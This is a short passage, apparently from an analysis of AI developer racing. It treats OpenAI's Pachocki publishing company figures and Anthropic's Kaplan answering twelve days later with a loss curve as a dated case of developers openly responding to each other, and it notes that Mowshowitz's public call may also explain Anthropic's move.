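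The exchange is also evidence about racing, as one of the few dated cases in which one developer openly responded to another. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, which a developer concerned only with winning would avoid. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, "responding in kind" and so also revealing more to a rival. In the meantime, Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic to do this, so OpenAI's example may not have been the only reason.
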